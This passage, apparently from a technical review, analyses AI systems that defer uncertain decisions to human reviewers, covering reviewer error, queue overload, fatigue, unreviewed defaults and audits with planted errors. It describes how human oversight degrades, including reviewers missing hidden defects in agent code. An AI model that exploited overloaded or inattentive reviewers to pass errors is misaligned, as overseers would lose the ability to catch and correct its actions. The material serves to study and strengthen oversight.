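Each review in the running example prevents 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 errors on average, so avoiding one error takes five reviews, or about 11 with the stricter threshold.

Chain-of-Self-Questioning, the method in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, can be judged in the same way. A model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average rating is high enough. At the strictest setting, eleven models withheld answers to an average of 100.5 of 817 questions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had got 31.3% of those withheld questions wrong.

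Nobody reviewed the withheld questions, so the study does not show what referral would have achieved. If a reviewer got 10% of them wrong, review would prevent about one error for every 4.7 questions reviewed. A reviewer who got more than 31.3% wrong would make the results worse than step-by-step reasoning alone.

A variant of the method counts only the items that a correct answer requires. It withheld answers to 92.7 questions on average, and 36.0% of those answers were wrong. The main version looks slightly better on the paper's own measures, giving wrong answers to 8.9% of all questions compared with 9.2% for the variant. If reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, system risk would be 10.1% for the main version and 10.3% for the variant. But the variant needs about 8% fewer reviews, so an operator might reasonably prefer it.

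Both versions also use three model calls per question, where ordinary reasoning uses one. The operator pays for all three calls on every question, including the large majority that never go to review.

The number of reviews per avoided error depends on the task's difficulty as well as the deferral rule. In the TriviaQA comparison from *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the untrained model with a threshold was wrong on 86.8% of the questions it deferred, so a reviewer with a 10% error rate would avoid one error for every 1.3 reviews on average. However, that model was wrong on 39.8% of all questions, compared with 13.1% for step-by-step reasoning in the self-questioning study.

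### The review needed to reach a target

A hospital may be unable to put a price on a wrong audit verdict. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues applied to the clinical audit, instead asks how much review is needed to reach a chosen level of reliability. Reliability is 1 minus the system risk:

reliability = *c* × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − *c*) × reviewer success

The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review. If both prices are constant, the cheapest policy for a given agent is the one with the fewest reviews, so the study could compare policies without dollar figures. It has four steps:

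1. Run each agent once on every case and save its verdict and confidence.
2. On half the cases, find the threshold that needs the least review while the estimated reliability is at least 5 points above the target.
3. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. Calculate a lower 95% confidence limit on reliability in the second half. The system qualifies only if this limit reaches the target.

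Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases, split into halves of 375. Over a range of targets, 95% of the selected policies qualified with the 5-point margin in the second step, compared with 46% without it. The margin helps because a threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on the next.

The main comparison is between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 at a target of 76%. The two gains and the held-out accuracy in the table follow from the published results.

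| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy without review, held-out half | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Cases sent to review, held-out half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower limit on reliability | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Abstention gain | 8.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Realised gain | 10.4 points | 13.4 points |

Both systems qualify, but GPT-5.4 is less reliable despite the extra review. Both gains are larger for GPT-5.4 even though it is less accurate on the held-out cases.

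Claude Sonnet 5's better confidence score is probably the main reason for the difference in review, since Chatrath and colleagues chose the thresholds on the first half, where the two systems were equally accurate. But their accuracy differed by about 6 points on the held-out half, so the comparison of final reliability is between systems of different accuracy.

Comparing systems at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate in the first half, and Qwen had the better confidence score, yet Qwen needed human review for 61.9% of decisions, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's available thresholds were so far apart that the first one to meet the target greatly exceeded it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

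### What the assumed reviewer contributes

These reliability figures cannot exceed 90%, because the assumed reviewer success rate is 90% and no system reached 90% accuracy on its accepted cases at any coverage the study observed. A better agent or better reviewers could raise that limit. At a reliability target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of cases to review.

Chatrath and colleagues calculate a break-even reviewer success rate, the lowest rate at which the chosen threshold still qualifies, to show how much a result depends on the assumed rate. The break-even rate was 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. It was 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so that system would fail if reviewers were slightly worse than assumed. Before deployment, a hospital can check whether its clinicians reach the break-even rate by having them review a sample of deferred cases with known answers.

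They also repeated the whole procedure with other assumptions. The table shows the share of cases sent to review. The last column averages this share over all 16 systems and 31 targets, and the other two columns use the 76% target.

| Assumed reviewer success | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
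| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

When reviewers make more mistakes, more cases need review to reach the target because each review contributes less. The difference in review needs between the two systems is 27 points if reviewers are right 80% of the time and less than 2 points if they are always right. The finding that systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review therefore depends heavily on how often reviewers are right, which nobody measured.

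GLM-5.2 sent the smallest share of cases to review, 10.9%. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%. It would still have failed at that threshold with perfect reviewers, because they could have improved the results only on the cases they reviewed.

GLM-5.2's failure was due more to the choice of threshold than to the model itself, which was still one of the three most accurate systems in the first half. When 80% reviewer success was assumed from the start, the procedure selected a stricter threshold that sent 37.6% of cases to review, and GLM-5.2 passed.

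Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified by sending every case to human review. With only five confidence levels, it had no other threshold that met the target plus the margin. Its reliability was therefore exactly 90%, the assumed success rate of the reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues mark this result as "not a deployment", but it would look like a success in a table that listed only which systems qualified.

About 22% of runs had a serious defect in how the agent reached its verdict, sometimes when the verdict was right. Counting those runs as failures also raised average review from 53.0% to 69.8%. In the paper's results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 qualify for deployment under this stricter definition of success, with 46.9% and 41.6% review, although the paper says that neither is deployable.

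### Three ways to score a deferral

An evaluation that gives each system a single score must assign a value to each deferral. It can count the deferral as correct, add a fixed penalty, or score the outcome after review. The table applies each method to the running example, assuming that reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and that the fixed penalty is 0.15 errors per deferral, which corresponds to $10 a review. Lower figures are better.

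| | Always act | Defer 200 | Defer 400 | Defer all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral counts as correct | 100 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Deferral costs 0.15 errors | 100 | 70 | 84 | 150 |
| Errors after review | 100 | 60 | 64 | 100 |

*Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems* counts appropriate deferrals as correct and only confident wrong answers as true failures. It tested six models on screening 2,729 studies from five systematic reviews for relevance. The model that ranked first under the usual measure, which emphasises finding every relevant study, was among the weakest under the new one. It had confidently included too many studies and almost never deferred.

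This method needs no information about reviewers, so a developer can use it before any review process exists. It also exposes a model that does well by guessing confidently. But using it amounts to assuming that review is free and always right. The score then depends heavily on which deferrals count as "appropriate", because a system that defers everything would score perfectly if every deferral earned credit.

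A fixed price, as in Chow's rule, prevents this. In the example, deferring everything becomes the worst policy, and multiplying each score by $200 gives the total cost at $10 a review. The price makes the trade-off explicit, and an evaluator who is unsure of the price can report results for several values. But using one price means assuming that every deferred case is equally difficult to review, although the system defers the hard cases by design.

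*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, 2024) measured how doctors do on such cases. Sixty-six doctors classified ovarian tumours in ultrasound images from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors assessing each examination. Tissue analysis provided the right answer independently of the doctors. The joint risk-coverage curve plots system risk at each coverage, counting the AI's errors on the cases it accepts and the doctors' errors on the rest.

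Konuk and colleagues found that doctors made more errors on the cases where the AI was less certain. The doctors still did better than the AI on its least certain cases, so deferring those helped, but deferring more cases beyond a "sweet spot" made the results worse. The running example shows a similar pattern. With the earlier table of thresholds and 10% reviewer error, system risk falls from 10% at full coverage to 5.8% at 60%, then rises to 8.3% at 20%. An ordinary risk-coverage curve would keep falling as coverage dropped, which would make deferring almost everything look best.

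Konuk and colleagues found that on images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, joint systems scored about 4% higher than either the doctors or the AI alone on F1, which combines missed cancers and false alarms, and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. Every joint system also outperformed both the doctors and the AI alone, but that result is weaker than it sounds because they chose the best threshold using the test data. The thresholds ranged from leaving every case to the doctors to leaving every case to the AI, so the best one could never do worse than either alone. They warn that a threshold chosen in one setting may not suit another.

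Konuk and colleagues argue that standard measures can favour the wrong confidence score. In their example, a network with rescaled confidence scores was unremarkable on those measures but did best when paired with doctors. However, its summary scores for joint performance on familiar data were the same as for the network without rescaling. Their evidence for a sweet spot is more convincing than their evidence about which confidence score to use.

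Measuring the outcome after review gives the system risk directly, without assuming how often reviewers are wrong. This requires a correct answer from a source other than the reviewer. Evaluators also have to report the cost of review, because otherwise a policy that needs 200 extra reviews to avoid two errors looks like an improvement. Doctors who assess images for a study may also behave differently from those who receive only the AI's difficult cases. Palomba and colleagues leave the effect of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

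Checking the final outcome can reveal mistakes that a deferral rate cannot. *A TALE OF TWO THRESHOLDS*, a 2026 conference abstract, tested a system that screens records together with one human reviewer and defers uncertain ones. With realistic human errors, the system found at least 95% of the relevant records and left 2% to 3% for manual review. When the AI's scores became unreliable, the system deferred 12.6% of records and still found 97.5% of the relevant ones. But when the reviewer tended to go along with the AI, the system found fewer than 90%, while deferrals and disagreements stayed low.

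## What happens when reviewers are overloaded or unavailable

A deferral prevents an error only if someone reviews the case before the decision takes effect. Suppose all the reviewers in the running example are away for a day, and the software carries out every deferred decision without review. All 100 errors then go through, as they would have if the system had never deferred, but the abstention gain for that day is still 5 points.

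The realised gain does change. If reviewers reach a random share of the deferred cases and the system carries out the rest, then

**realised gain = (1 − *c*) × share reviewed × (deferred-case risk − reviewer error)**

With 200 deferrals and a reviewer error rate of 10%, the realised gain is 4 points if reviewers reach every deferred case, 2 points if they reach half and zero if they reach none.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

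### Capacity, utilisation and waiting time

Reviewer capacity is the number of cases the reviewers can finish in a day. Utilisation is the number of cases that arrive in a day divided by that capacity. If the reviewers in the example can finish 250 cases a day, 200 deferrals give a utilisation of 80%. Cases still have to wait, because deferrals sometimes arrive in clusters and some reviews take longer than others.

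The simplest queueing model treats the team as a single reviewer who takes one case at a time. Cases arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. The average time a case spends with the team, including the review itself, is then

average stay = 1 / (capacity − deferrals per day)

| Deferrals a day | Utilisation | Average stay | Cases waiting or under review |
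|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 0.02 days | 4 on average |
| 240 | 96% | 0.1 days | 24 on average |
| 400 | 160% | keeps growing | 150 more each day |

Raising deferrals by a fifth, from 200 to 240 a day, makes the average stay five times as long, from 0.02 days to 0.1 days, or from about 10 minutes to 48 minutes in an eight-hour day. Losing one reviewer can have a larger effect. If five people each review 50 cases a day and one is ill, 200 deferrals use up all the remaining capacity and the queue no longer settles at any average length.

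At 400 deferrals a day, the backlog reaches 750 cases after a five-day week, which is three days of work for the team. If the operator goes back to 200 deferrals a day, the team can spare 50 reviews a day for the backlog and needs 15 working days to clear it.

The average review time does not determine the wait by itself. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that also accounts for how much review times vary:

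average wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × average review time

Here *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average, and the wait excludes the review itself. The exponential model has *v* = 1, which gives a wait of 0.016 days at 200 deferrals. If the deferred cases were a more varied mix of quick and very slow ones, with *v* = 4 and the same average review time, the wait would be 0.04 days.

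Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on errors that get past review and come back to the same team as extra work. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with an AI draft, but a few AI-drafted tasks take much longer because someone has to repair them later. AI assistance shortens the wait only if the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time when working by hand. Below that level, the extra variability outweighs the time saved.

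Rework can also push a team past its capacity. In the running example, 60 errors a day remain after review. If the reviewers have to correct them, and each correction takes as long as a review, the daily load rises from 200 reviews to the equivalent of 260.

Review capacity that is adequate today may become inadequate. If the number of decisions grows by 30% a year and the system keeps deferring a fifth of them, deferrals will exceed the capacity of 250 a day after about ten months. Doubling the capacity to 500 delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proves that a load growing by a constant percentage eventually exceeds a capacity growing by a constant amount, and therefore proposes a cap on the load that enters review. The proposal is meant for institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached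 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An operator whose own agent produces the deferrals has more control, because it can loosen the deferral threshold.

### Defaults for cases that nobody reviews

If the system defers 400 cases a day and reviewers can check 250, the other 150 have no reviewer. Unless someone decides how to handle those cases, the software's default behavior will apply. The table shows the main options, assuming reviewers are wrong on 10% of the cases they check.

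| What happens to the 150 cases | Errors that take effect each day | Decisions not taken |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, chosen at random | 77.5 | 0 |
| Carried out, most confident first | about 61 | 0 |
| Blocked | 49 | 150 a day |
| Left waiting | 49 | 150 more each day |

The 400 deferred proposals include 76 errors, so if a random 150 go unreviewed, they contain 28.5 errors on average. Another 25 errors remain among the 250 reviewed proposals and 24 among the 600 accepted ones. The total of 77.5 errors gives a system risk of about 7.8%, compared with 6.4% if reviewers could handle all 400 deferred proposals.

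The 150 unreviewed decisions meet the definition of accepted decisions because they took effect without prior review. If the log counts them as accepted, coverage is 75%, selective risk is 7% and the gain is 3 points. A log that records only where the system first sent each case will still show a gain of 6 points.

The order of review greatly affects the number of errors. If reviewers start with the least confident proposals, the 150 left over come from the 200 that only the stricter threshold defers, and about 8% of those are wrong. Carrying them out adds 12 errors, compared with 28.5 when reviewers work in order of arrival.

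Reviewers might also try to review all 400 cases by spending 37.5% of the usual time on each. This leaves fewer errors than reviewing a random 150 at normal speed only if reviewer error stays below about 13%. If reviewer error reaches 19%, the same as the error rate of the deferred proposals, 100 errors remain, as many as with no review.

Blocking prevents 28.5 errors but also stops about 121 decisions that would have been right. If blocked decisions count as no loss, system risk appears to be 4.9%, which is lower than if every case had a reviewer, and losing more reviewers could lower it further. Blocking has a lower expected cost than carrying out 150 decisions chosen at random only if a blocked decision costs less than 19% as much as an error, or $38 when an error costs $200. A late supplier payment may well cost less than that, but an unsent alert about a patient probably costs more.

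Letting cases wait keeps the chance of a proper review, but the delay can harm people. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies content moderation, where hate speech can do more harm the longer it stays up. The paper derives a rule for which post a reviewer should take next. The rule favours posts that take little time to review and for which further delay would do the most harm, and it corrects for how often the AI puts posts in the wrong category. In a simulated queue with ten categories, based on real online comments, the modelled harm from delay was lower under this rule than under the best of 672 configurations of a deep reinforcement-learning method.

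Reviewing cases in a good order can limit the harm from delay, but the backlog will still grow if cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them. Making cases wait is therefore a sensible default only when the overload is temporary. Naito's proposal also makes cases above the cap wait, in the hope that this will discourage some submissions. In a simulation with assumed parameters, the proposal postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but most runs lost that advantage if the deterrent effect faded within about six years.

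An operator can set different defaults for different actions, for example by blocking irreversible actions and carrying out reversible ones. The choice matters most when no reviewer is available, because the default then determines the outcome of every deferred case.

### Deferral rules that account for capacity

A fixed confidence threshold defers the same cases no matter how long the review queue is. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes an early alternative called DeCCaF. The paper applies it to financial fraud detection, where a team of analysts shares the alerts and each analyst can handle only a limited number.

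In DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the probability that an alert is fraudulent, and a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that alert correctly. An optimiser then assigns each alert to the classifier or an analyst to minimise the expected cost of errors while keeping everyone within their workload limit. The operator can change the limits without retraining the models, which suits a team with changing shifts and days off.

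Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on teams of nine synthetic analysts because they found no large public dataset with decisions from several people. DeCCaF reduced the cost of misclassification by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The synthetic analysts' mistakes depended on the details of each case, which is more realistic than random mistakes, but real analysts' mistakes may be harder to predict.

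They also warn against training the classifier and the deferral rule together, as Mozannar and Sontag do. A classifier trained this way can concentrate on the cases it keeps, which leaves it weakest on the ones that normally go to a person. Suppose joint training lowers the errors among accepted proposals in the running example from 40 to 30, but raises the errors among the 200 deferred proposals from 60 to 120. The total with reviewers present falls from 60 errors a day to 50. But if no reviewers are available and the system carries out deferred proposals by default, joint training raises the total from 100 to 150.

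The abstention gain would rise from 5 to 11.25 points, largely because the deferred proposals got worse. An operator who might lose reviewers should therefore also check the always-act risk, which rose from 10% to 15%.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) makes the deferral rule depend on the length of the experts' queue. In the experiments, one question arrives in each round and a language model answers it. The system then either sends out the answer or passes the question to a pool of experts. The queue holds at most eight questions. When it is full, the system must send out the language model's answer, however doubtful it is.

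The best policy compares the expected penalty for a wrong answer with the penalty for one more deferral, including the delay it causes for later questions. This delay grows with the backlog, so the policy defers less as the queue fills. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts can finish a question in 35% of rounds. If they could answer every question immediately, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. At the 35% rate, the formula for the last round gives a threshold of 69% when the queue is empty, 44% when three questions are waiting and 9% when seven are.

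When reviewers are busy, an answer that would go to an expert in a quiet period can go straight to the user. Coverage and selective risk both change with the backlog, so selective risk measured when the queue is short will probably underestimate the risk in busy periods.

The system has to learn how accurate its answers are at each confidence level, and it gets that information only from questions it defers. If it overestimates its accuracy at one level, it may stop deferring those questions and so get no more reviews that could correct the estimate. KL-PBD, the method Saketos and colleagues propose, assumes an accuracy below the one observed so far and narrows the difference as more reviews come in, so the system defers more at first.

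A simulation of 100,000 rounds used small Qwen models' real answers to mathematical and medical questions. The confidence score was the share of 20 attempts that agreed on an answer. On the medical questions, the larger of the two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed. A policy that treated the score as a true probability had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of KL-PBD. The score was more informative on the mathematical questions, and there the simpler policy was often competitive.

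The experts in this simulation are always right, no matter how long the queue is. This makes deferral look better than it would be with real reviewers, and the overestimate is likely to be largest when the experts are busiest.

### How congestion changes what reviewers check

A busy reviewer can also check each case less carefully. Bartolucci and Vivo derive how much a reviewer should check if the aim is to minimise the combined cost of errors and delays. The reviewer glances at an AI draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Checking removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk per unit of time, but it also delays every case behind this one. The reviewer should skip any draft whose risk is below

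threshold = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of checking × loss from a missed error)

The cost of reviewer time includes the delay to other cases, so the threshold rises with congestion.

In their numerical example, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. Utilisation rises from 50% to 62%, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. The average deferred case in the running example has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the reviewer would check it under the first threshold and accept it unchecked under the second.

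The drafts that reviewers still check also get shorter checks. Under the formula, the reviewer stops as soon as the remaining risk falls to the threshold. A draft with a 60% chance of error before review has a 10.6% chance afterward in the quieter case and a 32.9% chance in the busier one. Reviewer error on such drafts roughly triples, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and is behaving sensibly.

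Bartolucci and Vivo's result describes an ideal reviewer, and they did not observe any real ones. It does show that reviewers can check poorly under pressure without being lazy or misplacing their trust, so telling them to be more careful may not help. It also gives a reason to doubt the running example's constant 10% reviewer error rate, because a rate measured when the queue is short may be far too low for the days when the system defers most. Paying reviewers by the case could make matters worse, because a missed error would then harm the reviewer less than it harms everyone else, and the reviewer's own threshold would be higher.

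### Reviewers whose accuracy changes during the day

Fatigue is another reason reviewer error can rise with workload. If reviewers are wrong on a constant 10% of cases, deferring 400 cases leaves a total of 64 errors a day. If they are wrong on 20% of the cases after the first 200, the total is 84.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built reviewer fatigue into a deferral method called FALCON. Their simulated reviewer first improves with practice and then tires. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls to 50%. Only cases sent to the reviewer cause fatigue, and the reviewer doesn't recover until the next session. FALCON counts those cases and learns when to save the reviewer for later, while keeping the total number of reviews within a set range.

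On four image datasets, in sessions of 100 or 200 images, FALCON was more accurate at every level of coverage than four methods that assume constant human accuracy. But the assumptions heavily favour FALCON. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the tired reviewer's accuracy falls to between 40% and 50%, while the AI is right 65% of the time, so any method that keeps sending hard cases to that reviewer will do badly. How much FALCON would help a hospital or a bank depends on whether its reviewers tire nearly as much.

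The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns from sequences of past decisions how a reviewer's accuracy tends to change, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. In use, it also takes into account whether the reviewer was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome. It can therefore respond to a reviewer who gets better after lunch as well as to one who gets steadily worse.

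Most of the tests use simulated reviewers, but one replays the real answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. Compared with a deferral rule that ignores time, the new method raised the whole system's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The smallest gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the pattern learned in advance. In the matching simulations, removing the information about recent mistakes lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. If a team's performance falls at the same time every day, a timetable that defers less in those hours might do almost as well as the full method. Information about recent mistakes matters more when a reviewer has an unusually bad day. But a system that has almost stopped deferring to a reviewer will receive few new decisions from them and may not detect when they recover.

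In a further test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues based the reviewer's accuracy on a study of radiologists' fatigue over a working week. They exaggerated the changes to make differences between methods visible. The method did better in this test too, but the exaggeration makes the size of the improvement a poor guide to how much it would help in a real hospital.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates fatigue in a reviewer who approves a coding agent's actions, such as editing files or deploying software. A language model and a few fixed rules give each of 125 actions a risk score, and actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer. Turan calls the share of actions sent to the reviewer the escalation rate. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum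 of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer can handle 25 reviews before tiring, asking for approval of every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, because the reviewer catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions among the last 60 or so. Escalating 64% of actions is better but still requires 80 reviews, more than three times that capacity. The risk score was too poor on these deliberately difficult actions to justify fewer reviews.

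Turan states that the advantage of partial escalation follows from assumptions about the reviewer and is not a finding about people. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, so one who never tired would catch every dangerous action under full escalation. The labels are also one person's judgements, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous. The simulation supports the idea that there can be too much review, but it does not justify adopting 64% as a target.

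### What measurements of people show

Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions, and the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 17 to about 28 per 100 healthy cases. The study compared times of day, so it does not show how accuracy depends on the number of cases waiting.

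Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. This one example cannot show that the workload caused the error.

Research on patent examiners gives better evidence about time pressure. Naito cites a study of promotions that gave examiners less time for each application. After being promoted, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This happened even though promoted examiners have more experience, which suggests that hurried review lets more bad applications through.

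*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements of people supervising AI agents. Thirty-six participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants had been told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent for as long as they liked.

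Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate was 57% among the seven advanced programmers and 17% among the six beginners, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed few of the mistakes.

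The study did not vary the workload, so its results come from people who were not overloaded. If reviewers in the running example caught 39% of the 60 wrong proposals and never overturned a right one, the realised gain would be about 2.4 points instead of 4, even with no queue. Real reviewers may do better, since most participants were intermediate programmers and the researchers designed the defects to be hard to see.

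Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code, so the figures do not show that looking longer would have been enough to catch the defect. But if careful review does take that much longer, a team that can skim 250 cases a day could properly review only about 134, and 200 deferrals would overload it.

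Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the effect is real, a stricter threshold could weaken review even when reviewers have enough time for every case, because it sends them more correct proposals and they go longer between the errors that keep them alert.

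## How to report the gain with review and intervention rates

A report on abstention gain also needs three rates that describe the human work. The deferral rate is the share of decisions that the system withholds. The review rate is the share that a person examines, before or after they take effect. The intervention rate is the share in which a person changes, blocks or takes over the outcome.

In the running example, the system defers 200 of 1,000 decisions, a deferral rate of 20%. Reviewers correct 54 of the 60 bad proposals and wrongly overturn 14 of the 140 good ones, which makes 68 interventions. That is 6.8% of all decisions but 34% of reviews. A reader who sees "34%" without its denominator could conclude that reviewers change about a third of all decisions.

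The review rate exceeds the deferral rate when someone also checks accepted decisions. If an auditor examines 40 of the 800 accepted decisions after they have taken effect, the review rate is 24%, while the deferral rate stays at 20%. The auditor should find about two errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where a person can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses results from many cases to improve the system later. An after-the-fact audit is systemic oversight, so it may lead to a better threshold but cannot stop the errors it finds from taking effect.

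Corrections from audits therefore belong on a separate line. Adding them to the 68 interventions on deferred cases gives 70 interventions in 240 reviews, which lowers the intervention rate from 34% to 29% even though reviewers handled the deferred cases in the same way. The audit also takes time, and if the five reviewers from the queueing example do it themselves, their utilisation rises from 80% to 96%.

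Other publications use "intervention" differently. Gaube and colleagues include escalating a case and retraining the system. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the actions an agent can't clear under its security policy, and assumes that a person would approve each one. Under the definitions above, these approvals are reviews. The count also covers only the tasks the agent completes. If two agents each need one approval per task, and one completes 50 of 100 tasks and the other completes all 100, their counts are 50 and 100, so the worse agent appears to need half as much human work. The paper also reports the share of tasks completed with at most a set number of interventions, which corrects for this.

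### What a low intervention rate can mean

Suppose reviewers change only 18 of the 200 deferred cases, so the intervention rate is 1.8%. The proposals may have improved, the system may be deferring cases that are no riskier than the rest, or the reviewers may be approving cases without checking them. The table gives an example of each, assuming for simplicity that reviewers never overturn a correct proposal.

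| | Better proposals | Needless deferrals | Inattentive approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong proposals among the 200 deferred | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Errors among the 800 accepted | 8 | 80 | 40 |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Abstention gain | 1.8 points | 0 points | 5 points |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 82 | 82 |

The intervention rate is the same in all three cases, but the number of remaining errors differs. The abstention gain is also misleading, since it is highest where the reviewers are inattentive. Needless deferrals and inattentive approval leave the same number of errors but need different remedies. With needless deferrals, the operator needs a better confidence score, and more training for reviewers would achieve almost nothing.

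Two checks can tell these cases apart. The first is an audit of accepted decisions, where the error rate would be 1% if the proposals have improved and 10% if the deferrals are needless. The second is an audit of reviewers' approvals, which is necessary to detect inattentive approval. In the table, 42 of the 182 approvals by inattentive reviewers are wrong (23%), compared with 2 of 182 in the other two cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, and asking reviewers to record a reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing.

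In its audit toolkit *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, asks organisations to log every override with its reasons. In the running example, that log would contain the 14 good proposals that reviewers overturn but not the 6 bad ones they approve.

A high intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. A reviewer who overturns 34% of deferred cases at random also makes 68 interventions. If the decisions are yes-or-no, this corrects about 20 bad proposals and spoils about 48 good ones. The total is then about 127 errors a day, compared with 100 if the system always acted.

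*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) defines measures that detect this. "Accept-on-wrong" is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer approves, and "reject-on-correct" is the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns. Both are 10% in the running example. The "reliance slope" is the approval rate for correct proposals minus the approval rate for wrong ones, here 90% − 10% = 80 points. It is zero for a reviewer who approves everything or overturns cases at random. All three require the correct answer from a source other than the reviewer.

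### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planting errors in the review queue provides that answer in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends inserting made-up failures, outputs known to be wrong, or replays of past near misses, and measuring how many the reviewers catch. For past cases, an evaluator first takes plenty of time to establish the right answer, then compares it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

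If the reviewer approves a planted case, the software must stop it from taking effect. The operator should leave planted cases out of the coverage, risk and intervention figures because the system did not propose them.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the operator plants five errors a day for ten days and reviewers catch 45 of the 50, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%. Planting more errors would narrow the interval but could also change the catch rate itself, because reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert than usual. Five planted errors a day raise the share of wrong proposals in the running example's queue only from 30% to 32%, but they would more than triple the share in a queue where 1% of proposals are wrong.

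The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and the reviewers need their usual amount of time. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much time can matter, although its reviewer was an AI model, so the numbers do not carry over to people. The model checked financial drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the source accounts, and all of them when it had nine look-ups.

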